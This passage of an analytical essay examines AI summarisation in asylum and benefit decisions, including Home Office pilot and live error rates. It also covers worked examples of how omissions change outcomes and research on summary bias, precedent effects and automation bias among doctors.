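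Even those figures overstate the summarisation pilot's ability to detect a change, because the Home Office reported outcomes only for the most common nationality. If a third of the cases in each group came from that country, the pilot could reliably detect only changes of about 28 points or more. The Home Office did say that the numbers were too small to test for differences across all characteristics, and it recommended further monitoring.

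Reviewers scored a sample of decisions from each group on Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system. Similar shares passed, and the reviewers linked none of the failures to the tool. The Home Office did not give the sample size. If reviewers scored 40 decisions from each group, for example, they could reliably have detected only a difference in pass rates of about 31 percentage points or more.

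Calibre is a rough measure. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett calculated that 54 per cent of sampled asylum decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's own analysis gave 62 per cent, and inspectors could not reconcile the two. Technical specialists did the scoring, and in the year to March 2025, which covers both pilots, senior caseworkers rated only 28 per cent of their assessments of decisions satisfactory. Specialists had also vetted the summaries. Comparing a summary with a transcript is a different task from assessing a decision, so the 28 per cent doesn't apply directly to the summaries, but it is a reason to suspect that the specialists missed some faulty ones.

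The Home Office's evidence on whether the summaries influenced decisions comes from interviews with 11 caseworkers. None felt that the summary had influenced their decision, or could have, because it did not replace any stage of the process. But people are poor judges of what has swayed them, as the experiments in a later section show. The caseworkers' answers also fit badly with the survey, in which 20 of 26 caseworkers said the summary helped them understand the case quickly. A text that helps a caseworker understand a case could surely affect her decision, for better or worse.

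### From checking every summary to checking very few

Every caseworker could use the search tool from July 2025, and the summarisation tool launched on 27 April 2026. Seventeen days before that launch, an MP asked the Home Office about its tools' error rates. The minister for asylum replied in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), with the pilot's 9 per cent figure and the 23 per cent of its users who lacked full confidence. He added that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had agreed the methods.

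*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a newsletter article based partly on freedom of information releases, reports that in later checks specialists had examined 203 summaries since the launch. They passed 139 and failed 45, which leaves 19 unexplained. The failure rate is 22 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 17 to 28 per cent if the specialists chose the summaries at random.

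Open Rights Group reports that specialists checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July. These are almost certainly the same 203 summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it generated, but it handles an average of 17,515 cases a month. Illingworth divides 203 by four months of cases to get about three in every thousand.

This calculation is unreliable. The tool ran for little more than three of those months, and correcting for that alone raises the share to nearly 0.4 per cent. The 17,515 may also include many cases with no new interview to summarise, given that the whole queue for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025. If only half of them had a summary, specialists checked about 0.7 per cent.

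The small share of summaries checked hardly affects the estimate of the failure rate, because a random sample of 203 is about as precise for 20,000 summaries as for 70,000. How specialists picked the 203 matters more, since a sample weighted towards long or difficult interviews would overstate the failure rate. The small share is serious for claimants, though. In the pilot, a specialist read every summary before a caseworker could rely on it, but in live use around 99 per cent or more get no such check. If the ministry generated 50,000 summaries in those months (an assumed figure) and 22 per cent were bad enough to fail, about 11,000 claimants had a failing summary in their file.

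How serious those faults are depends on what "failed" means. The Home Office told a requester in September that a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. A useless but harmless summary can therefore fail. Specialists also score four other criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not make a summary fail. A specialist could still fail a summary with a glaring omission by calling it not useful, but the form does not require her to.

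That is a strange way to mark a summary, because a caseworker who remembers the interview can spot an invented fact more easily than an omission, which leaves nothing on the page to notice. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to reject a summary.

Open Rights Group says the live error rate is higher than the pilot's. The raw figures support this, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two checks used different standards. Under the live check, a summary can fail for being unhelpful, which raises the error rate, but some omissions are allowed, which lowers it.

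The second review, in which specialists look again at summaries that failed or that someone flagged, narrows the gap. Specialists had reviewed 56 summaries this way, and 30 of them failed. Only 45 summaries had failed the first review, so at least 11 of the 56 were included because someone had flagged them. Flagged summaries may also explain the missing 19. If the second review is final, the confirmed failure rate is about 15 per cent.

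| Check | Summaries that failed | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, before caseworkers saw them | About 30 of 334, if the logged cases are the right base | 9% | 6–13% |
| Live use, first review | 45 of 203 | 22% | 17–28% |
| Live use, confirmed on second review | 30 of 203 | 15% | 10–20% |

On the most charitable reading, specialists would fail roughly one in seven live summaries. The Home Office recommended in its own evaluation that any limitations be addressed before a full rollout, and these figures suggest that it had not done this.

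Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a feedback inbox. According to Illingworth, it received seven reports in four months, and he argues that the low number reflects the inbox rather than the quality of the summaries. He is right that voluntary channels under-report, and a busy caseworker who spots an error may just ignore the summary. Since thousands of summaries probably failed, the ministry can't use the small number of reports as evidence that the tool works. It also can't tell whether caseworkers are catching the errors without reporting them or missing them.

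### "Required to read all evidence"

The Home Office's main defence is that a person reads everything and decides. Norris (2026) said in a second written answer headed *Asylum*, on 28 April, that decision makers could not use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence and case notes first. He also pointed to regular quality checks on whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of the claim.

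He is right in one sense, because the tool makes no recommendation, so a caseworker can't adopt one the way a Nevada referee can adopt a draft. But she can still read the summary and only skim the transcript. The safeguard is the instruction to read the transcript, which works only if caseworkers follow it.

Illingworth argues that the time saving shows caseworkers don't read the full transcript. He points out that the 23 minutes came out of time spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This goes too far, because caseworkers could have read every page once and saved the time they would otherwise have spent going back to find things. Assuming 250 words a page, a 50-page transcript has 12,500 words and takes about 50 minutes to read once at an ordinary pace. Caseworkers with summaries spent an average of 49 minutes, and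 many transcripts must have been shorter than 50 pages. The pilot figures are consistent with full reading and also with a good deal of skimming.

Caseworkers are more tempted to skim in live use. Tuckett found that 84 per cent of caseworkers thought senior managers prioritised quantity of output, while 2 per cent thought they prioritised quality. Managers had raised productivity targets in July 2025, when no core unit was meeting its quality target. About 42 per cent of decision makers left in a year, typically after about 11 months in the job. A new caseworker who takes over a departed colleague's case has no memory of the interview to compare with the summary.

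*AI in Asylum Decisions*, a parliamentary briefing (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), points out that caseworkers have no duty to verify the tools' output against the original material. A caseworker who reads the summary and then the transcript hasn't necessarily checked one against the other, because she may read the transcript looking for what the summary led her to expect. The ministry's quality checks assess the interview and the decision but not the summary.

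Even a perfect summary would reflect the faults of the interview. In the year to October 2025, reviewers rated only 64 per cent of sampled interviews satisfactory. Inspectors found caseworkers asking claimants to keep their answers short and failing to explore important facts. If a caseworker cut a man off before he explained whom the police were looking for, the summary cannot include his explanation, and its tidy headings may make his account look more complete than it was.

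### What outsiders can check

Outsiders could answer some of these questions by reading the prompt, but the Home Office has refused to release it. If the model were told to summarise "the claimant's reasons for fearing return", the caseworker would begin with the case for protection, whereas if it were told to list "inconsistencies in the claimant's account", she would begin with grounds for refusal, drawn from the same transcript. There is no sign that the model is really told to look for inconsistencies, but nobody outside the ministry can rule it out. Claimants can't correct the summaries because they don't see them, which matters to the legal opinion against the tools.

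The Home Office has also withheld material on the pilots. In a decision notice of 8 June, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026), the Information Commissioner ruled that the department could withhold information about their evaluation under exemptions for policy formulation and for information provided in confidence. In April, another Home Office minister said in a written answer, *Asylum* (Tapp, 2026), that the department had not confirmed whether it would publish its data protection assessments. By October it had released redacted versions.

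The Home Office confirmed that it had not followed the AI Playbook, the government's guidance for departments that use AI, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. That would be a fair explanation for the pilots, which ended before the Playbook came out in February 2025, but it is a poor one for the two rollouts that followed, as Alsherif and Deen note.

Inspectors have looked at the tools only briefly. Tuckett gave AI one paragraph in an inspection that finished four months before the summaries went live. By then every unit had the search tool, and its effectiveness and reliability "were varied". In the inspectors' survey, which closed in August 2025, 95 of 252 caseworkers had used it. Of the 137 who gave an opinion on whether the AI tools they had used made them more productive, 40 per cent agreed and 28 per cent disagreed. Some may have been rating other software, because 38 caseworkers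 said they had used other AI tools for interviews or decisions.

Inspectors also found signs that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. The ministry does not permit Copilot for either purpose. Managers said they had dealt with these cases, but the cases still weaken the official defence, which depends on the same staff reading every page, as instructed, when unsupervised.

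Open Rights Group wants the chief inspector to examine the tools and the Home Office to suspend them in the meantime. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit and describes the tools as "still in early deployment and iteration". It has said that trained specialists make the decisions and that it will publish updated results, according to *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, a UA.News summary of a Guardian report.

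Those results could settle much more than the pilots did. To detect a change of five percentage points in the grant rate, the ministry would need about 1,570 cases with summaries and as many without, a modest number for a department that handles thousands a month. The ministry could have collected them by introducing the tool in one unit after another. Because it gave the summaries to all caseworkers from April, it would now have to withhold them from some to make the comparison.

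## What do models leave out or change when they summarise a case?

Summaries can be faulty in at least five ways, and a failure rate such as the Home Office's 22 per cent doesn't show which faults occurred. A short invented case file can illustrate all five.

Anna Boyle, a warehouse worker, claims compensation for a back injury she says she got lifting a crate on 3 March. The file contains three pieces of evidence: a text from a colleague that afternoon, asking how her back was; a doctor's note from the next morning, recording a strain "possibly from lifting"; and a request she made two weeks earlier to change shifts because her back ached.

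| Kind of change | What the summary might contain | What the file contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "She completed an accident form the same day." | No accident form |
| Omission | Nothing about the colleague's text | The text |
| Emphasis | Three sentences on the shift request, one on everything else | Three items of similar length |
| Certainty | "The doctor found a strain caused by lifting." | "Possibly from lifting" |
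| Order | The shift request first, then the accident | The accident first, the shift request last |

Changes of emphasis and order affect how a case is framed, but a change of certainty can make the summary false. The sentence saying the doctor found that lifting caused the strain is false, and it could decide the claim.

The details that models invent in real use can be as ordinary as Boyle's accident form. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three commercial products that draft doctors' notes recorded a physical examination after telephone consultations. They had rewritten the patient's history as an examination, probably because medical notes normally include one.

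### How a true summary can reverse a decision

Suppose an official must decide whether Boyle more likely than not hurt her back at work, and starts from even odds (1 to 1). Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability if she was hurt at work divided by its probability if she wasn't. Say the ratio is 3 for the colleague's text, 2 for the prompt visit to the doctor and 1/4 for the shift request, meaning the request is four times as probable if she wasn't hurt at work.

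Bayes' rule, in its odds form, multiplies the starting odds by each ratio in turn:

1 × 3 × 2 × 1/4 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 1.5/(1 + 1.5), or 60 per cent, so Boyle wins. The multiplication assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether she was hurt at work. If she saw the doctor only because her colleague urged her to, the two items together would count for less than 6. But the effect of an omission is easy to see:

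| Missing from the summary | Odds | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 60% | Boyle wins |
| Shift request | 6 | 86% | Boyle wins |
| Doctor's visit | 0.75 | 43% | Boyle loses |
| Colleague's text | 0.5 | 33% | Boyle loses |
| Colleague's text and shift request | 2 | 67% | Boyle wins |

If the summary leaves out the colleague's text, every sentence in it is still true, but an official who reasons perfectly from it will refuse the claim. The number of omissions is a poor guide to the harm they do. In the last row, a summary with two omissions leaves the official closer to the right probability than a summary with either one alone, because one of the missing facts would raise the probability and the other would lower it.

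Omissions mostly change the outcome in close cases. Leaving out a helpful fact turns a win into a loss when the fact's ratio is greater than the odds on the full file. Boyle's odds are only 1.5 to 1, so omitting either helpful fact would reverse her win. If they were 20 to 1, her probability would still be 87 per cent without the text.

The same arithmetic applies when a summary changes how certain a statement is. If "caused by lifting" makes the doctor's evidence worth 6 instead of 2, Boyle's probability rises from 60 to 82 per cent, although nobody gave that stronger evidence. Emphasis and order don't affect the calculation, since the product is the same in any sequence. They matter only to the extent that real readers depart from the formula, and experiments in the next section show that they do.

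### Why proofreading doesn't find the loss

A proofreader checks each sentence of the summary against its source in the file. Boyle loses her claim because of a summary in which every sentence passes this check. The summary also seems complete, because a sore back, a crate and a doctor's note make a coherent story. To find what is missing, the proofreader has to read the file and look for each of its facts in the summary, but the summary was supposed to save someone from reading the file.

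Fox and colleagues tested whether a second model could do this reading, using doctors' notes, and found that models detected added or altered facts much better than missing ones. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one intact note and one containing a single fault. The faulty note lacked a fact from the consultation in 298 pairs and had an added or altered fact in the other 202. Models then read the transcript and scored the notes, using eight different designs of check. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the checks scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the faulty note from the intact one when a fact had been added or altered, and 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

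Improving the wording of the question and taking a vote among several answers did not make the checks usable. It helped to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. A question such as "Does the note mention the colleague's text?" gives the model something specific to look up, which "Is anything missing?" does not. Even so, the better of two versions caught only 37 per cent of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6 per cent of the intact ones. Fox works for Composo, an AI evaluation company with a commercial interest in the subject, but the result does little to promote automated checking.

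People may not share this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as plain factual errors. That is one medical study, and its result doesn't apply to an official who sees only the summary.

### How often the picture changes

The closest measurement to the Boyle example comes from finance. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini summarised 300 sections of quarterly company filings in which managers discuss their results. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged each company's prospects as good, neutral or bad, once from the full text and once from the summary. The two judgements differed for 31.5 per cent of the filings. When the same models reread the full text, their judgement changed for 7 per cent, so most of the difference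 came from the summary.

Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25 per cent of the facts in the filings but only 9 per cent of those in the summaries, which tended to keep the headline results. Restoring the missing caveats brought back the original judgement in 37 per cent of the reversed cases, compared with only 16 to 19 per cent when the same number of other facts from the same filing were added. The loss of caveats therefore explains a good part of the reversals, though far from all of them.

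These were models judging companies, and a three-way choice is easier to change than a yes or no. On the other hand, the summaries were about 4 per cent as long as the originals. At 250 words a page, Pell's 200-word summary is a little over 1 per cent of his 60-page file, so the model would have to leave out even more. Lee and colleagues also found that a simple change to the prompt helped. When it told the model to keep the caveat or comparison that each point needed, the share of changed judgements in the filings fell from 31.5 to 21.2 per cent.

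Omissions are common in medicine too. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) reports a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, in which software flagged possible omissions in model-written summaries and two clinicians judged them. The clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary. An omission counted if either clinician confirmed it, which raises the figure somewhat, but the software may also have missed some omissions.

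Changes of tone are harder to interpret. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model classified each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 21.86 per cent of cases. More than half of these changes were from positive or negative to neutral, and no model switched between positive and negative in more than about 3 per cent of its summaries.

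A caseworker probably wants a flat summary of an angry letter, but a flat summary of an asylum seeker's account of his detention may remove the details that show how much danger he is in. Alessa and colleagues also found that 5.94 per cent of summaries resembled the first third of the original markedly more than the middle third. Many files open with the agency's own allegation, and in those cases this bias towards the start favours the agency.

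### Who asks, and whom the file is about

The prompt usually gives the model a role or names a reader, and this can change the summary. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law. The models summarised each decision four times: as a judge, as a lawyer for each side and with no role. Other models then extracted the facts from each decision, labelled them as helpful or unhelpful to one side, and checked which ones each summary included.

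Summaries for defence lawyers and for lawyers in private disputes kept fewer facts than summaries for judges, though they were no shorter. In criminal cases, o1 wrote about 670 words for a defence lawyer and 380 for a judge, and used the extra words for argument.

The summaries showed little partisanship in their choice of facts. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, summaries for the defence kept helpful facts at a rate 1.2 percentage points higher than unhelpful ones, and summaries for the prosecution at a rate 0.1 points higher. Summaries produced by a plain request to summarise the judgment, with no role, favoured the defence most, by 4.7 points. These differences are small relative to their spread, so they are weak evidence that a role changes which side's facts are kept.

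Three people with Swiss legal training saw a far bigger difference when they read summaries of ten of the decisions. They judged all of o1's defence-lawyer summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20 per cent of its prosecutor summaries. The slant presumably lay in the argument and wording, since the prompt had told the model to support the client and rebut the other side. The experiment therefore tested those instructions as much as the roles. The lesson for an agency is much the same, because a prompt written for a fraud team will also contain instructions. The results may not fully apply to case files, however, because the court had already settled the facts in these judgments, whereas a case file still contains both versions of what happened.

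Models slant some summaries according to who the file is about, even without being instructed to. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made a male and a female version of 617 real descriptions of older people's care needs from a London council. The two versions of each description differed only in gender. He then had four models summarise both versions at six lengths, so any consistent difference between the male and female summaries must come from the model.

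Llama 3's summaries did not differ significantly between men and women, but those by Google's Gemma did. Gemma used words for physical health about 5 per cent more often for men than for women, and words for mental health about 8 per cent more often. "Disabled" appeared 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex", as in a complex medical history, appeared 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's mentioned delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

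Rickman checked whether Gemma invented illnesses for men or left them out for women. Across all four models, he found 18 invented diagnoses in 29,616 summaries, or roughly one in 1,600. He searched for only 54 medical terms, so the total number of inventions must be higher, but most of the gender gap evidently came from omissions and vaguer wording.

No caseworker could notice this on the job, because there is no otherwise identical file about a man to compare with that of the woman with "health complications", and what her summary does say is accurate. The council allocates care by need, so Rickman is concerned that women described in this way could receive less of it. His study examined the summaries but did not measure the care that followed.

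We can't tell from these studies how much of this newer models have fixed, because none of them ran the same test on a 2024 model and a late-2026 one. Rickman tested Gemma and Llama 3, which date from 2024 and are small enough to run on a single computer. Alessa and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo and three other small models that are now very old. The results don't suggest that age is the main factor, though. Gemma showed more gender differences than Rickman's 2019 comparison models, while Llama 3, from the same year as Gemma, showed none. GPT-5.4-mini, a much more recent model, still changed the judgement on nearly a third of the company filings, so an agency has to test whichever model it plans to use.

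### When past cases change the draft

In Nevada's design, the model receives earlier appeals along with the file, so different appeals can lead to different drafts for the same file. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* by giving models a written policy, a request and three similar past cases, then altering only the past cases.

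One request was for a refund on a computer game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. The policy guaranteed refunds only for games played for less than two hours and left other requests to discretion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six attempts when the three past cases were marked "deny", and in six of six when the same cases were marked "approve".

Across 65 close calls under nine real policies that the researchers had paraphrased, switching the recorded decisions raised approvals by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna. On a set of fictional policies, the switch raised approvals by 31 points for Claude Haiku 5.5. All three models date from 2026, so the fault persists in recent models.

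The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the past cases included no recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved the new request 26 percentage points less often if those cases clearly deserved approval than if they deserved denial. The new request may have looked weaker beside the stronger cases. The drop was about the same size whether human annotators would have approved or denied the new request, so it wasn't a correction towards the right answer.

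The recorded decisions have the most effect when the past cases closely resemble the new request. When the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy, the effect of the decisions fell from 43 points to 9, although the effect of the facts hardly changed. The decisions also had little effect on requests that weren't close calls. But retrieval systems are designed to find close matches, and claimants most need a fair reading when their case is a close call. If an old appeal about a text message ended in a wrong denial, a search for cases like Pell's will tend to find it.

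Yao and colleagues had a model decide each past case from scratch before showing it, to remove wrong decisions from the record. On their planned measure, this reduced the shift caused by wrong decisions by an estimated 31 to 50 per cent, short of their goal of 70 per cent.

### Does "summary only" keep the model out of the decision?

British immigration judges may use Copilot to summarise a case but not to analyse it. The invented asylum appeal showed how a list of issues can amount to analysis.

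The arithmetic for Boyle's file shows how large the effect can be. If the model lists the issue as "whether the claimant injured her back on 3 March", her earlier backache is evidence against her, with its ratio of 1/4. But many compensation schemes also cover work that makes an existing condition worse. If the model lists the issue as "whether lifting the crate caused or worsened a back condition", the earlier ache hardly counts against her, since a sore back is easier to hurt. With a ratio of 1 instead of 1/4, her probability rises from 60 to 86 per cent on the same evidence.

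A summary can also add a view the court did not adopt or leave out part of its reasoning. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark for the risks of using models in Korean courts, includes a test summary of a Supreme Court ruling that a mortgage contract was void because the person who signed it lacked the capacity to decide. The summary added an argument that treating the contract as void was better than treating it as voidable, a preference the court had not adopted. GPT-4o accepted this summary, but the correct answer in the benchmark was to reject it. In a second example, the summary gave the right outcome but left out the court's explanation of why appearing in person and signing did not prove that the signer understood. Qwen3.5-9B, a small recent model, accepted that summary.

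Some tasks do comply with the ban on analysis. "List every dated document in the file, in order" leaves the model little to decide, and a clerk can check the result by counting, but "List the relevant events" requires a view on what the case is about. The ban is still useful because it keeps the model from showing the judge a proposed outcome. However, it doesn't stop the model from influencing the decision, and a court that relies on the ban should have the judge write the list of issues herself.

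### Human summaries leave things out too

Defenders of these tools reply, correctly, that people also write poor summaries. Fox and colleagues had hoped to use clinicians' notes as a standard of accuracy for their tests. When they audited 98 of these notes against the transcripts, every one had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, missing facts made up 56 per cent of discrepancies of all grades. The clinicians also recorded tentative judgements as certain. One transcript had "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note gave a definite diagnosis.

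The audit was strict, because a good short note leaves out much of what a patient says. It also doesn't show that models do better. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31 per cent of 565 notes from three commercial AI products, but they used a different method from the audit, so their figure isn't comparable with the clinicians' 100 per cent.

Few studies directly compare model summaries with human ones. In the Swiss study, summaries by legal experts for a law blog leaned towards the defence by 1.2 points, the same as the model's defence-lawyer summaries and less than its plain ones. Rickman cites research in which models summarised healthcare records better than people did. There seems to be no such comparison for benefit appeals or asylum claims, and the Home Office's checks produced a failure rate for machine summaries but none for human ones. A caseworker's own summary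 of Boyle's file might not be more complete, since a busy caseworker could easily skip the colleague's text.

### One prompt, thousands of cases

The stronger objection to machine summaries is that a shared prompt can make them all omit the same kind of evidence. If the prompt in Boyle's state specifies "the medical evidence and the employment records", the model may leave the colleague's text message out of her summary, and similar messages out of the summary of every other claim that depends on one.

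Models risk leaving out the same topics each time they summarise a document, because their priorities vary little between runs. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes et al., 2025) tested 13 models on summarising research papers and meeting transcripts at lengths from 10 to 200 words, five times each. It tracked which questions about the original a reader could answer from the summary. A model's ranking of topics was almost the same from run to run, with a correlation of 0.98. Its choice of individual facts was less stable, at about 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so a fact that it only just includes in one summary may be missing from the next.

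Those priorities matched the importance ratings of human experts only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.24. The experts didn't agree much among themselves either. Their correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across the four kinds of text and averaged 0.37. GPT-4o fitted more information into 200 words than a smaller model did, but its priorities were no closer to the experts'. The models' stated priorities were also a poor guide to what they put in their summaries.

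If a model consistently leaves out the same kind of evidence, one fault can affect every claim that depends on it. As a rough example, suppose 1,000 claims a year depend on a message from a workmate, and 50 officials summarise 20 of them each. If each official has a 10 per cent chance of being someone who ignores such messages, about 100 claims a year will lack the evidence, and in most years the number will be between 20 and 180. If one model summarises all 1,000 claims instead, and its prompt has a 10 per cent chance of the same fault, the average is still 100, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all 1,000 claims lack the evidence and a 90 per cent chance that none do.

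A lawyer who represents several claimants may notice the officials' mistakes because similar claims end differently. But when the model leaves the message out of every summary, the refusals are consistent and look like settled practice.

Using a second model helps with some of this. In the company filings, Lee and colleagues cut the share of changed judgements from 31.5 to 25.6 per cent by merging summaries from two models. Giving a model fuller instructions and having it check disagreements between summaries against the original reduced the share to 19.5 per cent. But that check depends on the summaries disagreeing, and two models working from the same instructions may both leave out the colleague's text. Trienes and colleagues found that models from the same developer did not consistently agree with each other more than with other developers' models, so choosing a second model from a different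 developer may not help much either.

Once somebody finds the fault in Boyle's case, the agency can correct the prompt. If it has kept a record of which prompt produced which summary, staff can also find every claim summarised with that prompt and reopen those whose files contain a message.

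## How far does a draft move the person who signs it?

A faulty summary harms Boyle only if it changes what the official decides. One official may wonder whether anyone at the warehouse noticed she was hurt, open the file and find the colleague's text. Another may rely on the summary and refuse the claim. Researchers have run many experiments on how people respond to summaries, recommendations and drafts, but mostly with doctors, students and members of the public.

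### Three routes, and an experiment for each

A draft can lead an approver to a different decision in three ways. It can leave out a fact, frame a fact so that it counts for more or less, or propose an outcome first, from which she may then adjust too little. The draft in Pell's case could do all three by leaving out the screenshot, opening with the handbook and recommending a denial. If the referee then denies him benefits, nobody can tell which of these made the difference. To find out, an experimenter has to vary one at a time and randomly assign the versions to referees.

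To test omission, she could give every referee the same summary but add a sentence about the screenshot for a random half. If the referees have only the summary, the difference between the two groups' denial rates measures how much that fact matters to them, which the odds calculation for Boyle's file estimated in theory. She could then repeat the test with referees who also have the 60-page file. If the difference disappears, referees are going back to the file. An agency needs the second result because its approvers have the file.

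To test framing, every version has to contain all the facts and differ only in wording, order or emphasis.

Anchoring is harder to isolate. An experimenter can keep the file and summary the same and randomly add "grant", "deny" or no proposal, but following the proposal isn't necessarily a mistake, because a draft that is right nine times in ten is good evidence about the answer. Measuring anchoring alone requires a starting number that carries no information. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, had German legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a hypothetical shoplifter. Those who rolled a 9 gave about eight months on average, and those who rolled a 3 gave about five. Only a few dozen people took part and no real sentence was at stake, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if a dice roll can influence a sentence,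 a reasoned official draft can probably influence a decision too.

### Reading the summary first

The best evidence that people stop at a summary comes from web searches. Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that Google users were less likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared with the results. Caseworkers may behave differently because, unlike someone looking for a restaurant, they have a duty to read further.

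In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when online shoppers see both a summary and the material behind it. They asked 278 American adults to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers edited Amazon's real summaries by hand so that each product had a positive and a negative version covering the same features.

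The summary moved people much further when it came first. The published regression implies these average shifts in attitude towards the summary's view, on a five-point scale:

| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Positive summary | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

The negative summaries may have had more effect partly because shoppers who already liked the description had more room to lower their rating than to raise it. The reviews, by contrast, had about the same influence whether they came first or second, so reading the underlying material did correct a first impression. But the survey showed participants only four short reviews, while a caseworker has to open a 50-page transcript herself.

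This tests the effect of order well but the effect of framing poorly, because the negative camera summary called the autofocus slow and the positive one called it fast, so the two versions disagreed about the facts. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers and colleagues, 2026), which Wang and colleagues cite, comes closer to testing framing. It found that AI summaries of social media arguments led readers to see polarised discussions as balanced. Alessa and colleagues had found that models often flatten the tone of what they summarise, and the result from Govers and colleagues suggests that readers take the flattened version at face value.

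If officials respond as the shoppers did, a summary influences approvers most when they read it before the hearing, as British immigration judges can.

Participants also seemed to misjudge what had swayed them. In about 28 per cent of cases, the summary moved a shopper's rating more than the reviews did, but the shopper ranked the reviews as more helpful. The reverse happened in about 5 per cent. The 28 per cent figure somewhat overstates the problem, since a shopper can sensibly find the reviews more helpful even if the summary moved her rating further because it came first. The finding is still a reason to give little weight to the statements of the 11 Home Office caseworkers who said that the summaries had not influenced them.

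### Doctors with wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested the effect of proposed outcomes more thoroughly than anyone else, often by planting errors in them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors saw the model's real recommendations, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

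Doctors who received the faulty versions scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 20). The loss on the three faulty cases must have been larger, at about 28 points each if the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model. If the errors affected only those doctors, they lost about 40 points on each faulty case.

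The trial had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points may come from correct recommendations helping the control group, and doctors with faulty advice may have done no worse than they would have alone. The result shows that 20 hours of training didn't make the doctors immune to faulty advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of 72 doctors trained in AI. Half saw ratings of how accurate ChatGPT-5.1 was likely to be, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Since both groups had the same cases, this suggests that misplaced trust caused part of the harm.

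In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 questions each. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

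The doctors switched to the model's answer 64 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the model was right. When they were right and the model was wrong, they gave up their correct answer 35 per cent of the time.

Whether those habits help or harm depends on how good the person was to begin with. Suppose Nevada's referees behaved like these doctors, their drafts were 90 per cent accurate (the minimum in the contract), and the referees' own mistakes were unrelated to the model's. In 1,000 appeals, the draft would have these effects:

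| Referee's accuracy alone | Mistakes the draft fixes | Right decisions it spoils | Right decisions with the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 87 | 30 | 907 |
| 90% | 58 | 32 | 926 |
| 95% | 29 | 34 | 945 |
| 98% | 12 | 35 | 957 |

The draft makes a referee more accurate if she is right less than about 94 per cent of the time without it, and less accurate if she is right more often than that. A referee who is right 98 per cent of the time may also be better at spotting a bad draft, in which case her accuracy would fall by less than the table suggests. If the referee and the model tend to get the same hard cases wrong, the draft would correct fewer mistakes. Nevada has not published its referees' accuracy without the tool, so it is unclear which row of the table applies to them.

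### Sources that reassure

Chanda and colleagues also asked the doctors whether the sources supported the model's answer. In cases where the doctor had first been right and the model was wrong, doctors kept their answer 23 of 25 times when they saw no support for the model in the sources, and 8 of 23 times when they thought a source supported it.

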